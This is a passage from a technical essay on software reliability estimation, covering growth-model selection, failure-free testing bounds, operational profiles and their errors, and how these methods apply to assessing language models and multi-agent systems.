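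Wood wanted predictions that were stable as well as accurate, since managers won't believe a model that estimates 50 remaining faults one week and 200 the next. His rule of thumb was that the predicted total should change by no more than 10% from week to week. The predictions usually stabilized after about 60% of the testing period. Release 3 took longer, and its predicted remaining faults fell from 109 to 23 in the last four weeks. Even then, the 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults.

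Predictions were worse when exposure was measured in calendar time instead of processor time. For Release 4, the calendar-time model produced no estimate until week 15, when it predicted a total of 457 faults. By week 19 the prediction had fallen to 85. With processor time, it moved only from 48 to 52 over the same weeks. Testers were sometimes idle while they waited for repairs, and the calendar-time model counted that idle time as testing that found no faults.

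### Choosing a model during testing

If no model is best everywhere, a test manager needs a way to choose one before field results come in. In *An Empirical Method for Selecting Software Reliability Growth Models*, Stringfellow and Andrews (2002) proposed repeatedly fitting several models to the weekly failure counts as testing proceeds. The manager uses the models that pass the method's checks to estimate how many failures remain and decide whether to release. According to Ullah and colleagues, managers can apply the method only after testers have completed 60% of the planned tests.

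Andersson (2007), in *A replicated empirical study of a selection method*, tried this method in a different development environment. It worked well after she changed the thresholds for stability and closeness of fit. The errors were small, but she was forecasting the total number of failures during functional testing, which is easier to predict than failures during customer use.

Ullah and colleagues adapted the method to open-source software, where there is often no test plan from which to calculate 60%. They used 21 releases of seven projects, including Apache and GNOME, and eight models. They fitted each model to the first three quarters of a release's fault record and kept it only if it met three conditions:

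- The curve explained at least 95% of the variation in the data.
- It predicted more faults than users had already reported.
- Its prediction stayed within 10% of the previous week's throughout the last quarter of the record.

Among the models that passed, they chose the one with the highest prediction, reasoning that underestimating faults is worse than overestimating them. The chosen model was the best of the eight in 17 of the 21 releases and the second best in the other four. The method did very well at choosing between models, but even the best of the eight can be quite inaccurate.

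Preferring high predictions would probably have worked badly at Tandem. For Release 1, the Yamada exponential model's predicted total fell only from 220 to 213 over the last three weeks, so it would probably have passed the stability check. Anyone following the rule would then have used its prediction of 113 residual faults, or an even higher one, instead of the Goel–Okumoto model's 33.

*Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* (2014) compared eight models on 11 large projects. The logistic and Gompertz models, both S-shaped, gave the best fits and the best predictions of the total number of faults. At Tandem, by contrast, the S-shaped curves had predicted too few faults. In the 2014 study, using the growth rate from a company's earlier projects also improved the predictions, which suggests that a company's own records may be more useful than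 a general ranking of models.

### The case for using the models

A manager setting a release date will make some guess about the remaining faults, with or without a model. *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992) collected the views of a panel of practitioners, who used the models to decide when to stop testing, estimate how much more testing a quality target would need, and plan support staff. Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola said that reliability measurement, together with other initiatives, had cut the faults reported in released software a hundredfold in four years. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from the models.

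Schneidewind's *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* describes how the main contractor for the Space Shuttle's flight software experimented with using a reliability model to estimate the fraction of failures still to come.

A rough forecast can be useful when errors in it don't affect the decision much. In the release example from Nagaraju and Fiondella, waiting for another 20 refits after the Goel–Okumoto rule first indicated release cut the excess cost from about 21% to about 5%, and waiting for about 40 cut it to 0.3%. Nobody could have known in advance to wait for 40, but requiring the rule to indicate release several times in a row is a sensible precaution.

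The panel of practitioners also had doubts. Brettschneider called confidence intervals "almost valueless", because the amount of testing varies in too many irregular ways for the calculation to be valid. James Yu of AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that serious failures such as outages seldom occur in testing, so there is little data on them for the models to use. His colleague William Everett had seen both successes and setbacks, and found that a major difficulty was modeling how customers use the software.

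### The National Academies' doubts

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report by a US panel advising on defense systems, was much more critical. It concluded that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. It also criticized the models for relying heavily on time, when the same program's reliability can vary with how it is used, and for leaving out the environment and the hardware.

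The objection about repairs is weaker than the one about use. Some models allow for bad repairs, and bad repairs caused few of the errors in the Raytheon radar system. Choosing a different curve, however, can't correct for tests that don't resemble real use.

The panel preferred models based on measurements of the code and its development, such as how many lines have recently changed, how complex they are and which developers worked together. It cites a study of a three-million-line Nortel system in which such a model found 58% of the failures in 20% of the files. Such models help managers decide where to test, but they don't predict how often the system will fail. The panel notes that nobody can directly measure, before deployment, how likely software is to fail in operation.

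The panel also noticed that many developers keep working until the program passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a curve to. The simplest estimate of reliability, the Nelson model, is one minus the proportion of test runs that failed, so the estimate is 100% for any program with no failures, whether it has passed ten tests or ten million. For these cases, the panel suggested methods designed for records without failures.

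### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a program fails on any demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent and drawn with the frequencies of real use. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough demands that a program exactly as bad as *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

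$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

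Sizewell B's target of one failure in 1,000 demands therefore requires 2,995 simulated emergencies without a failure. If each took ten minutes, one machine could finish in three weeks. Testing for a target ten times stricter would take about seven months.

A program has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 1 in 3,000, a third of the claimed limit, it has only a 37% chance of handling 2,995 demands without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 demands to support the same claim. If they repair the program after a failure, the strict approach is to start counting again, since the earlier demands tested a different program.

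The bound also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half, testers need twice as many demands. Repeated demands weaken the evidence too. If 3,000 invoices are 300 orders sent ten times each, they support a claim of about 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

### The Bayesian version

The 95% in this bound means that a program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 demands or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular program is good enough. To calculate that, an assessor has to state how likely each failure probability seemed before testing (a prior) and then update that prior with the test results.

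The simplest prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A program with failure probability *x* passes *n* demands with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ, so the assessor weights each value of *x* by that amount. The share of the total weight that lies below *p* is

$$P(x<p \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx} = 1-(1-p)^{n+1}$$

With a uniform prior on the failure probability, 2,994 failure-free demands are needed for 95% probability that it is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than for 95% confidence. After *n* failure-free demands, the chance that the program will survive the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 3,000 failure-free demands, the chance of another 3,000 is only about one half.

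Other priors can give very different answers. The National Research Council lists a Bayesian model by Thompson and Chelson that allows for the possibility that the program has no faults at all. If *q* is the probability that it has some, and a faulty program fails at the rate λ, the reliability over a period *t* is

$$R(t) = (1-q) + q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a program is fault-free and, if it has faults, considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 18 successful demands, the assessor will be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A second assessor also gives the program an even chance of being fault-free, but thinks a faulty version would fail just over once in 1,000 demands. This assessor needs 2,943 successful demands to be equally sure.

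The first assessor expects nearly all faulty programs to fail almost immediately, so 18 successes seem to rule out a faulty program. The second expects faults to be hard to find, which is more realistic for a program that has already been through debugging.

### Ultra-high reliability

For software that runs continuously, the equivalent bound is 3/λ hours without a failure, where λ is the claimed failure rate. Testing to the flight-control target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need 342 years, and any repair would restart the count.

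A realistic test can hardly distinguish a program that meets a target of one failure per billion hours from one that misses it badly. A program that just meets the target has a 99.999% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failure. One that fails once in a million hours, a thousand times too often, has a 99% chance. A test with no failures therefore raises the odds that the program is the better of the two by only about 1%. An assessor who is confident after the test that the program meets the target must have been almost as confident before it.

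Growth models don't reliably get around this. They forecast beyond the end of testing, but models that fit the same data about equally well can give very different forecasts. The Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the naval system's 26 failures reaches a rate of one failure per billion hours after about seven and a half years of testing. The Musa–Okumoto curve, fitted to the same failures by the same method, takes about 2.7 million years. The failure times are only about 1.5 times as probable under the Goel–Okumoto curve, which is too small a difference to show which forecast is right.

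Engineers can also build two versions of a program and combine them so that the system fails only if both do. If the versions failed independently, each could fail about once in 32,000 hours, and both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testers could support that rate for each version with about 95,000 failure-free hours, which is about 11 years on one computer or one year on 11 computers.

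The assumption that the two versions fail independently may be wrong. Two teams working from the same ambiguous specification may misread it in the same way, and a difficult input may make both programs fail. If only one in 1,000 of the first version's failures coincided with a failure of the second, the system would fail about 30 times as often as allowed. Showing by testing that coincident failures are rare enough would take the same three billion hours.

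Other evidence can support a strong prior. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, although the specification may be wrong. The developer's record on similar programs can also help, if the new program really is similar. In either case, the claim of one failure in a billion hours rests mainly on an argument about how the developer built the program, and testing is a check for gross errors in that argument.

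Use in service provides more operating hours than any other source, but still too few to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million hours annually. A year without failures would support a claim of about one failure in a million hours, provided that the software and the way airlines use it stay the same. Supporting the one-in-a-billion claim would take the fleet 1,000 years without failures.

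## The operational profile and what happens when it is wrong

Growth models and failure-free testing both need an accurate operational profile to predict failures in service. Musa and two colleagues introduced the operational profile in a 1987 book because they wanted tests to be as realistic as possible (Musa, 1996, *The Operational Profile*).

### Musa's procedure

Musa described a procedure for building a profile in a 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. The procedure starts with the people who buy the system and works down to the operations the program carries out.

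1. The customer profile divides buyers into groups that will use the system in similar ways and gives each group's share of total use.
2. The user profile does the same for the people who operate the system, who are often not the buyers. A company buys a telephone system, but its staff and their callers use it.
3. The system-mode profile divides use into periods or conditions in which the system behaves differently, such as daytime traffic and overnight maintenance.
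4. The functional profile lists the tasks users want done in each mode. Engineers can draw it up from the requirements before anyone writes code.
5. The operational profile lists the tasks as the finished program carries them out, and testers work from this list.

Engineers can skip any step that makes no difference to their system. For the other steps, they multiply each group's share by the frequencies within that group and add up the results.

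Musa's usual example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers call in and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail.

Suppose businesses account for 60% of the service's use and households for 40%. If fax calls make up 21% of business use and 6% of household use, their overall share is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.06, or 15%. If sales to households later raised their share of use to 70%, the fax share would fall to 10.5%, although nobody had changed the program.

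The probabilities in the table come from Musa (1999), *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*. The last column divides 500 test cases in the same proportions.

| Operation | Probability | Test cases out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
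| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Phone number entry | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
| Add subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

A subscriber sees forwarding a voice call as one function, but the program handles it as five operations, which make up 74% of use. Three of them involve pagers, so if every subscriber gave up their pager, 39% of the profile would move to other operations.

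Engineers new to the method often worry about where to get the probabilities. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa says the business side of the company often has the figures, but software staff don't look there. An earlier release may have usage records, and a new product usually needs a business case that estimates how much customers will use each function. If neither is available, engineers can make a reasonable guess.

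A single profile may also not match any actual customer. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. This reduced the wide variation among AT&T's customers to a set of test environments that a commercial project could afford to build.

### Allocating tests, and the rare critical operations

According to Musa, projects without a profile tend to divide their tests equally among functions, apart from the critical ones. With 500 test cases and 11 operations, each operation would get about 45 tests, so the four rarest, which make up 1% of use, would take 36% of the tests. Allocating by profile gives those four five tests in total, and testers can use the rest for calls.

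Musa's figures vary a little between publications. In 1999 he gave fax calls 15% of the test cases, and in the StickyMinds article they get 17%, or 85 out of 500.

The profile also determines how often testers run each case. In a load test, which runs many cases at once under realistic conditions, testers start operations at random times and select each one according to its probability in the profile.

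Allocating tests by frequency alone neglects rare but critical operations such as hardware recovery. Random selection would pick it once in a million demands, but every subscriber depends on it when it is needed. Musa therefore adjusts the allocation of test cases and test time for critical operations, and includes all of these operations in the regression test after each significant change to the program.

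Critical operations also need their own reliability targets. In Musa's example of an acceptance test, the system's objective is at most four failures per million calls. Hardware recovery is needed only about once per million calls, so the system could meet that objective even if recovery never worked. Testers who trigger the recovery 30 times without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time. Random testing would need about 30 million calls to produce 30 recoveries.

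The procedure is less realistic within each operation. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should handle in the same way, such as faxes forwarded to a number in the local calling area. According to the StickyMinds article, they choose among the classes with equal probability. Suppose 90% of faxes go to local numbers and fail 0.3% of the time, and the other 10% fail 3% of the time. The true failure probability is 0.57%, but testing both classes equally would give an estimate of 1.65%. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each class is.

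### From a profile to a failure probability

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a demand is for operation *i*, and θᵢ the probability that the system fails when it carries out that operation. The chance that a demand is for operation *i* and also fails is *p*ᵢθᵢ. Each demand is for exactly one operation, so these chances can be added to give the overall failure probability:

$$P = \sum_i p_i\,\theta_i$$

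The program and its faults determine θᵢ, and the users determine *p*ᵢ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this formula for language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several sets of questions, starting a new session for each. Two of the sets test reading comprehension. BoolQ has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high school level. GPT-4o's failure probability, the share of questions it answered incorrectly, was 9.1% on BoolQ and 44.8% on RACE-H.

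If 80% of users' questions are like BoolQ's and 20% are like RACE-H's, GPT-4o's failure probability is 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8%, or 16.2%. With the opposite mix, it is 37.7%. These mixes are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often real users ask either kind of question.

| Model | Fails on BoolQ | Fails on RACE-H | 80/20 mix | 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 44.8% | 16.2% | 37.7% |
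| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 18.0% | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 11.7% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 13.6% |

The mix of questions hardly matters for Claude Haiku 3.5, because it does about equally well on both sets. GPT-4o has the best score on BoolQ, but it is the best choice of the four only if more than 97% of the questions are like those in BoolQ. Its RACE-H score is surprisingly low, given that the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82%. Something in the test setup, such as the answer format, may have contributed.

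The relative difference between users grows over several tasks. If each task is an independent draw from the mix, GPT-4o has a 17% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure for the 80/20 users and 0.9% for the 20/80 users.

That calculation assumes that every user asks both kinds of question. If instead 80% of users ask only BoolQ-type questions and 20% ask only RACE-H-type questions, the average failure probability is still 16.2%. But the share of users who get through ten tasks without a failure rises to 31%, because the failures are concentrated among fewer users. The profile gives the frequency of each operation but not which operations occur together.

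### Demands that come in sequences

For many systems, the chance of an operation depends on what the user has just done. A Markov usage model represents this as a set of states, one for each thing the user might be doing, with a probability for every move from one state to another. To create a test case, testers start in the first state and pick each move at random according to these probabilities until they reach the final state.

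For example, suppose Fone Follower subscribers call in and enter a number. After each entry, 30% enter another number, 10% correct the one they just entered, and 60% hang up. After a correction, half enter another number and half hang up. About 18% of test cases (0.3 × 0.6) will then consist of two entries and a hang-up.

The average number of entries per call, *E*, follows from the same probabilities. Each entry leads to another one 30% of the time directly and 5% of the time after a correction, so *E* = 1 + 0.35*E*, which gives 1.54. There are 0.15 corrections per call. Engineers can get an ordinary operational profile from a Markov model this way, but they can't recover the order of operations from the profile.

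The order of operations matters when a fault depends on what happened before. If the program loses the subscriber's schedule whenever a new entry follows a correction, about 7% of calls will trigger the fault. Testers who run each operation separately will never find it, even if they run each one at the right frequency.

*A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* uses a Markov model to calculate a program's reliability from the reliability of its components and the way users move between them.

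Suppose number entry works 99.9% of the time and correction works 98% of the time. In the example above, about 0.46% of calls would then include a failure. If subscribers became more careless, so that 30% corrected each entry and only 40% hung up, 1.26% of calls would include a failure, nearly three times as many.

These models need much more data than a simple profile. A model with 20 states has up to 400 possible moves, and engineers have to estimate the probability of each one that matters. The models also usually assume that the next move depends only on the current state, so engineers would have to add states to show that a subscriber may be more likely to give up after three corrections. *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014), a survey of the different kinds of profile, identified many open questions about how to define and develop them.

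### How much a wrong profile matters

Engineers at Bell Labs reported a case of profile error in *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990). They used an operational profile to drive the testing of a large industrial system, and a reliability model to predict its quality in the field. The reliability measured in the beta test, when selected customers tried the system, differed from the prediction. The engineers attributed the gap to differences in the operational profile and changed their system testing as a result.

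Researchers disagree about how serious such errors usually are. Musa, who wrote about the question in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (1994), maintains in the later StickyMinds article that even a profile with errors is far better than none. Chen, Mathur and Rego were more worried. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, they generated random flow graphs to represent programs, introduced errors into the profile and calculated reliability with four models, including Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. But when researchers fitted several growth models to a real program with known faults and repeated the comparison under different profiles, errors in the profile did not greatly affect the accuracy of the predictions.

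The formula for failure probability can explain much of this disagreement. If the true frequencies are *p*ᵢ′ instead of *p*ᵢ, the true failure probability *P*′ satisfies

$$\frac{P'}{P} = \sum_i \frac{p_i\theta_i}{P}\cdot\frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

The engineers expect a fraction *p*ᵢθᵢ/*P* of failures to come from operation *i*. The ratio *P*′/*P* is therefore an average of the factors by which the individual frequencies are off, weighted towards the operations expected to cause the most failures. If every frequency is within 20% of its true value, the failure probability will be too. The error is even smaller if the operations are about equally likely to fail when used, since it then hardly matters which ones people use.

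The largest errors come from rare operations, because their frequencies can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose an answered voice call without a pager fails once in 100,000 times, and deleting a subscriber fails once in 500 times. In Musa's profile, these operations make up 18% and 0.05% of use, so they cause 1.8 and 1.0 failures per million demands. If the voice calls turn out to make up 20% of use, they will cause 2.0 failures per million. But if a price increase leads many subscribers to cancel, and deletions rise to 1% of use, deletions will cause 20 failures per million.

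When programmers repair faults during testing, a wrong profile also affects which faults they remove. Suppose users divide their demands equally between two operations, A and B. Each operation has ten faults, and each fault causes a failure in 1% of the runs of its operation. Testers run 1,000 tests, and programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The table shows what happens when testers give B fewer than half of the tests.

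| Share of tests on B | Failures per 10,000 demands, at the test frequencies | Failures per 10,000 demands, in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 15.6 | 25.3 |
| 20% | 27.3 | 67.8 |
| 10% | 36.9 | 184 |
| 5% | 30.4 | 303 |

A small error does little harm, but at 10% the program's failure rate in real use is five times the rate estimated from the tests. At 5%, the estimated rate is slightly lower than at 10%, but the actual rate is two thirds higher. Few tests reach the faults in B, so these faults survive and cause few failures in testing. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that errors grew nonlinearly.

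A change in the profile during testing can also look like reliability growth. If testers moved from the 20/80 mix of reading questions to the 80/20 mix, GPT-4o's failure rate would fall from 37.7% to 16.2% without any change to the model, and a fitted growth curve would forecast further improvement. Musa recommends plotting the failure intensity as a multiple of the target. In his Fone Follower example, it starts at nearly 16 times the target, and he advises waiting until it falls to half the target before considering release. Two of the most common causes of a significant rise in the plot are changes to the program and changes in how often testers select each operation. A misleading fall is harder to notice because people expect the failure intensity to fall during testing.

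### Reweighting the test results

If testers record their results separately for each operation, they can correct for a new profile without running new tests. They keep the estimates of θᵢ and put the new frequencies into the formula, as in the calculation for the two groups of GPT-4o users. They can also weight each individual result by its operation's share of real use divided by that operation's share of the tests.

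Reweighting test results to fit a new operational profile can't make up for a lack of tests. Suppose testers run 950 tests of operation A and 50 of operation B, and none of them fail. They can claim with 95% confidence that B fails less than about 6% of the time. If B makes up 5% of use, it adds at most about 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure probability. If its share rises to 50%, that limit rises to about 3 points. Testers would need about 500 tests of B, all without failure, to bring the limit back to 0.3.

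If nobody has tested an operation, its weight can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Without other evidence, the cautious assumption is that the operation always fails, so its whole share of use is added to the failure probability. A new operation that makes up 2% of use would then add two percentage points.

Reweighting also assumes that θᵢ stays the same when the profile changes. If new customers send longer faxes, or people start phrasing the same request to a language model differently, the old estimate no longer applies even though the operation has the same name. Dividing operations into narrower categories reduces this problem but leaves fewer tests in each category.

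### Rescaling a bound to a new profile

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, measures how often each part of the code runs instead of how often users request each operation. He starts from a limit on the harm that any one fault can still do after testing. For a fault that causes a failure with probability λ per test to fail on the next test after *T* tests, it must first have survived all of them. The chance of both is

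$$\lambda(1-\lambda)^T < \frac{1}{eT}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. A fault with a high λ would almost certainly have appeared already, and a fault with a low λ is unlikely to appear next. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/(*T* + 1). For *N* faults, the limit is *N*/(*eT*). A program that starts with 12 faults and goes through 10,000 tests therefore has an expected failure probability below 4.4 in 10,000, whatever the failure rates of the individual faults.

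This holds only if the profile stays the same. To adjust for a new one, Bishop assumes that the failure rate of a faulty piece of code is proportional to how often the code runs, and that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. If segment *j* has *L*ⱼ of the program's *L* lines and runs *q*ⱼ times per test and *q*ⱼ′ times per demand in service, the limit should be multiplied by

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{q_j'}{q_j}$$

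Suppose a program has a main section that always runs and two branches, all three of the same length, and each demand goes through one branch. If 99% of tests take one branch but users take each equally often, *S* is 17.2. Nearly all of the increase comes from the rarely tested branch, which runs 50 times as often in service as in testing. If the tests had been split equally and users had favored one branch 99 to 1, *S* would have been exactly 1.

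Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if it runs each branch in proportion to the amount of code that depends on it. In principle, the limit then stays the same for any real profile. Loops, shared subroutines and related decisions make a fair profile practically impossible for real programs, but testers can get closer to one.

Bishop tried the method on a program that calculates a reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. He ran the program for 10,000 cycles with random sensor readings from each of three distributions. One spread the readings evenly over the range, one concentrated them in the middle, and one concentrated them at the extremes. The table gives the value of *S* for each change of profile and an upper limit on *S* for a change to any other profile.

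| Readings in testing | Even in service | Extreme in service | Middling in service | Upper limit for any profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Middling | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 | 1,059.3 |

Testing with mid-range readings was by far the worst choice. Much of the program's code checks for readings near the limits, and six of the 140 executable segments never ran. Switching to extreme readings after such a test would raise the limit for 12 faults from 0.044% to about 15%.

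Bishop also knew how often each of the program's 12 faults caused failures under each distribution. He calculated that the failure probability would stay within the rescaled limit if the program went from middling readings in testing to evenly spread ones in service, or the reverse. The limit also held for a European Space Agency program with 28 known faults.

This conflicts with Musa's advice. If a reactor's readings are nearly always mid-range, a realistic test will use mid-range readings, and engineers will learn little from it about how the software behaves when readings become extreme. Because his assumptions need more checking, Bishop does not recommend giving up realistic tests. He suggests adding tests of the code that runs least and monitoring which code runs in service, so that engineers can recalculate the limit.

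The method has other weaknesses. It needs an estimate of the number of faults, which growth models often get wrong. It also gives an average for faults scattered at random through the code, so the actual result could be much worse if the faults were all in the branch that users turned to. And a segment may run as often as before but receive values that are more likely to make it fail.

That last problem makes the method unsuitable for a language model. The model performs largely the same calculations whether a question is easy or hard, so *S* would be close to 1 for any change in use. The formula would therefore predict that GPT-4o's users see no difference between the two mixes of reading questions. Engineers could still apply the method to the ordinary code around a model, such as the programs an agent uses as tools.

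### Intervals instead of single numbers

Engineers who are unsure of a number can carry a range of values through the calculation and report the resulting range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this in their method, HIP-LLM, mainly for the prior, which represents the assessor's beliefs before testing. They group tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains, such as BoolQ and RACE-H. For each subdomain, they combine the prior with the test results, as in the Bayesian calculations for failure-free testing. They then multiply each subdomain's success probability by its share of use and add up the products.

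Each prior is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and has the same effect as having already seen α successes and β failures. The assessor uses a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results.

Suppose a model succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and the assessor allows any α and β between 1 and 3. The estimated success probability is then between 57% and 71%. If the model succeeds on 700 tasks out of 1,000, every such prior gives an estimate of almost exactly 70%.

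Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so poor results in one lower the reliability estimates for the others. This helps when a subdomain has few tests, but it can mislead if the subdomains have less in common than the assessor thinks.

The ranges for α and β need to be chosen carefully. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues imagine an assessor who expects a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9, and they translate this into α between 8 and 18 and β between 2 and 4. The prior's mean is α/(α + β), so these ranges also allow a mean of 8/12, or 0.67, well below what the assessor expected.

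HIP-LLM can treat the shares of use as fixed or uncertain. In the experiments, the shares were proportional to the size of each question set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call this a stand-in that would not be suitable for a real deployment. They also limit the method to tasks that start in a new session, which excludes agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend the method to systems of several agents and add a way to get an interval for each frequency from a usage log. If *m* of the *M* demands in the log are for a given operation, its frequency lies between

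$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where *s* is a small number that the assessor chooses. It is as if there were *s* extra demands that nobody had seen, and either none or all of them were for this operation. With *s* = 2, three fax calls in a log of 20 give a range of 14% to 23%, and 300 in a log of 2,000 give 15.0% to 15.1%. An operation that never appears in the log of 2,000 could still make up as much as 0.1% of use.

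These intervals leave out sampling error, which is often larger. If 3 of 20 demands are fax calls, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true share is about 3% to 38%.

Tunctürk and colleagues tried their method on a system that looks up chemicals and reports the official hazard statements for each. They gave the final step, which reads the statements from an image of a web page, to three different models and combined the answers by majority vote. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements in the official record.

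GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, failed 30 times, always on substances with two or more hazard statements. The majority vote failed once, when one call was lost and one of the two remaining models left out a statement.

Tunctürk and colleagues assumed an operational profile in which 20% of demands were for substances with one hazard statement and 80% were for substances with more. They estimated that the voting system's failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%, a range of 2.6 percentage points. When they let the 20% vary between 5% and 35%, the range widened to 3.8 points. Their figures for the two kinds of substance imply that it then ran from 2.9% to 6.7%.

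The looser profile had a modest effect because the voting system's estimated failure probabilities for the two kinds of substance were only a few percentage points apart. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone, the estimates were 0.2% to 13.7% for substances with one statement and 42% to 44% for the others, so the same change in the profile would increase the width of its range from 0.038 to 0.146. A system that performs less evenly therefore needs a more precise profile.

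The same formula gives GPT-5-mini alone an estimated failure probability of 0.1% to 3.6%, so the voting system was no better than its best member, although it was much better than its worst. The calculation also includes the chance that the voting step itself fails. If that happened on 5% of demands, the system would fail about 8% to 11% of the time and lose most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

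All these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation counts ten readings of the same page as ten separate demands. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the range for the voting system became 4.8% to 40.7%, and they could no longer tell whether it was better or worse than the best model alone. The uncertainty about how the system would be used was small compared with the uncertainty from having tested only nine substances.

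Real usage data would be hard to apply to this profile because the profile sorts substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. A company with a log of requests would have to look up every substance itself before it could sort them. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule, but they haven't tested whether that predicts which substances the models get wrong.

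## Whether a stochastic agent has a fixed stock of faults

Even with a perfect operational profile, a growth model works only if the program's faults behave as the model assumes. The first three Goel–Okumoto assumptions are that the program has a finite number of faults, that each causes failures at the same steady rate, and that failures in one period are independent of those in the next. A conventional program keeps the same faults until someone changes it. An unchanged agent, however, may bill the customer with 140 items correctly on Monday and get the same order wrong on Tuesday, and it isn't obvious what a tester should count as the fault.

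### Three sources of chance

Whether the invoice program fails depends on chance only through which order arrives, while an agent's failure can depend on which task arrives, how the user words it, and what the agent happens to do.

The operational profile gives the probability of each task. Users word the same request in many ways, so each task also needs a probability for each wording. Zhao contrasts this with a calculator that ignores spaces, which gives the same answer to "17+25" with or without them, so one test covers every spacing. A language model may respond differently when the wording changes. Suppose 90% of users ask an agent to "invoice Harris for order 212" and it fails 2% of the time, while 10% write "can you sort out the Harris bill" and it fails 40% of the time. The failure probability for this task is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. A tester who tried only the first wording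 would report 2%.

Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap between prompt formats, which shows how much wording can matter. Zhao points out that the gap doesn't measure how often users choose the bad formats, and also warns against counting the same variation twice. A sample of real messages from a log already contains the users' wording, so only testers who write their own requests need to estimate the variation in wording separately.

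Combining the three sources gives

$$P = \sum_d p_d \sum_x K(x \mid d)\,\theta(x)$$

where *p*_d is the probability that the task is *d*, *K*(*x* | *d*) is the probability that a user words it as *x*, and θ(*x*) is the probability that the agent fails when it receives exactly that text. For a deterministic program that starts each demand in the same state, θ(*x*) is always 0 or 1. For an agent it can be anything in between.

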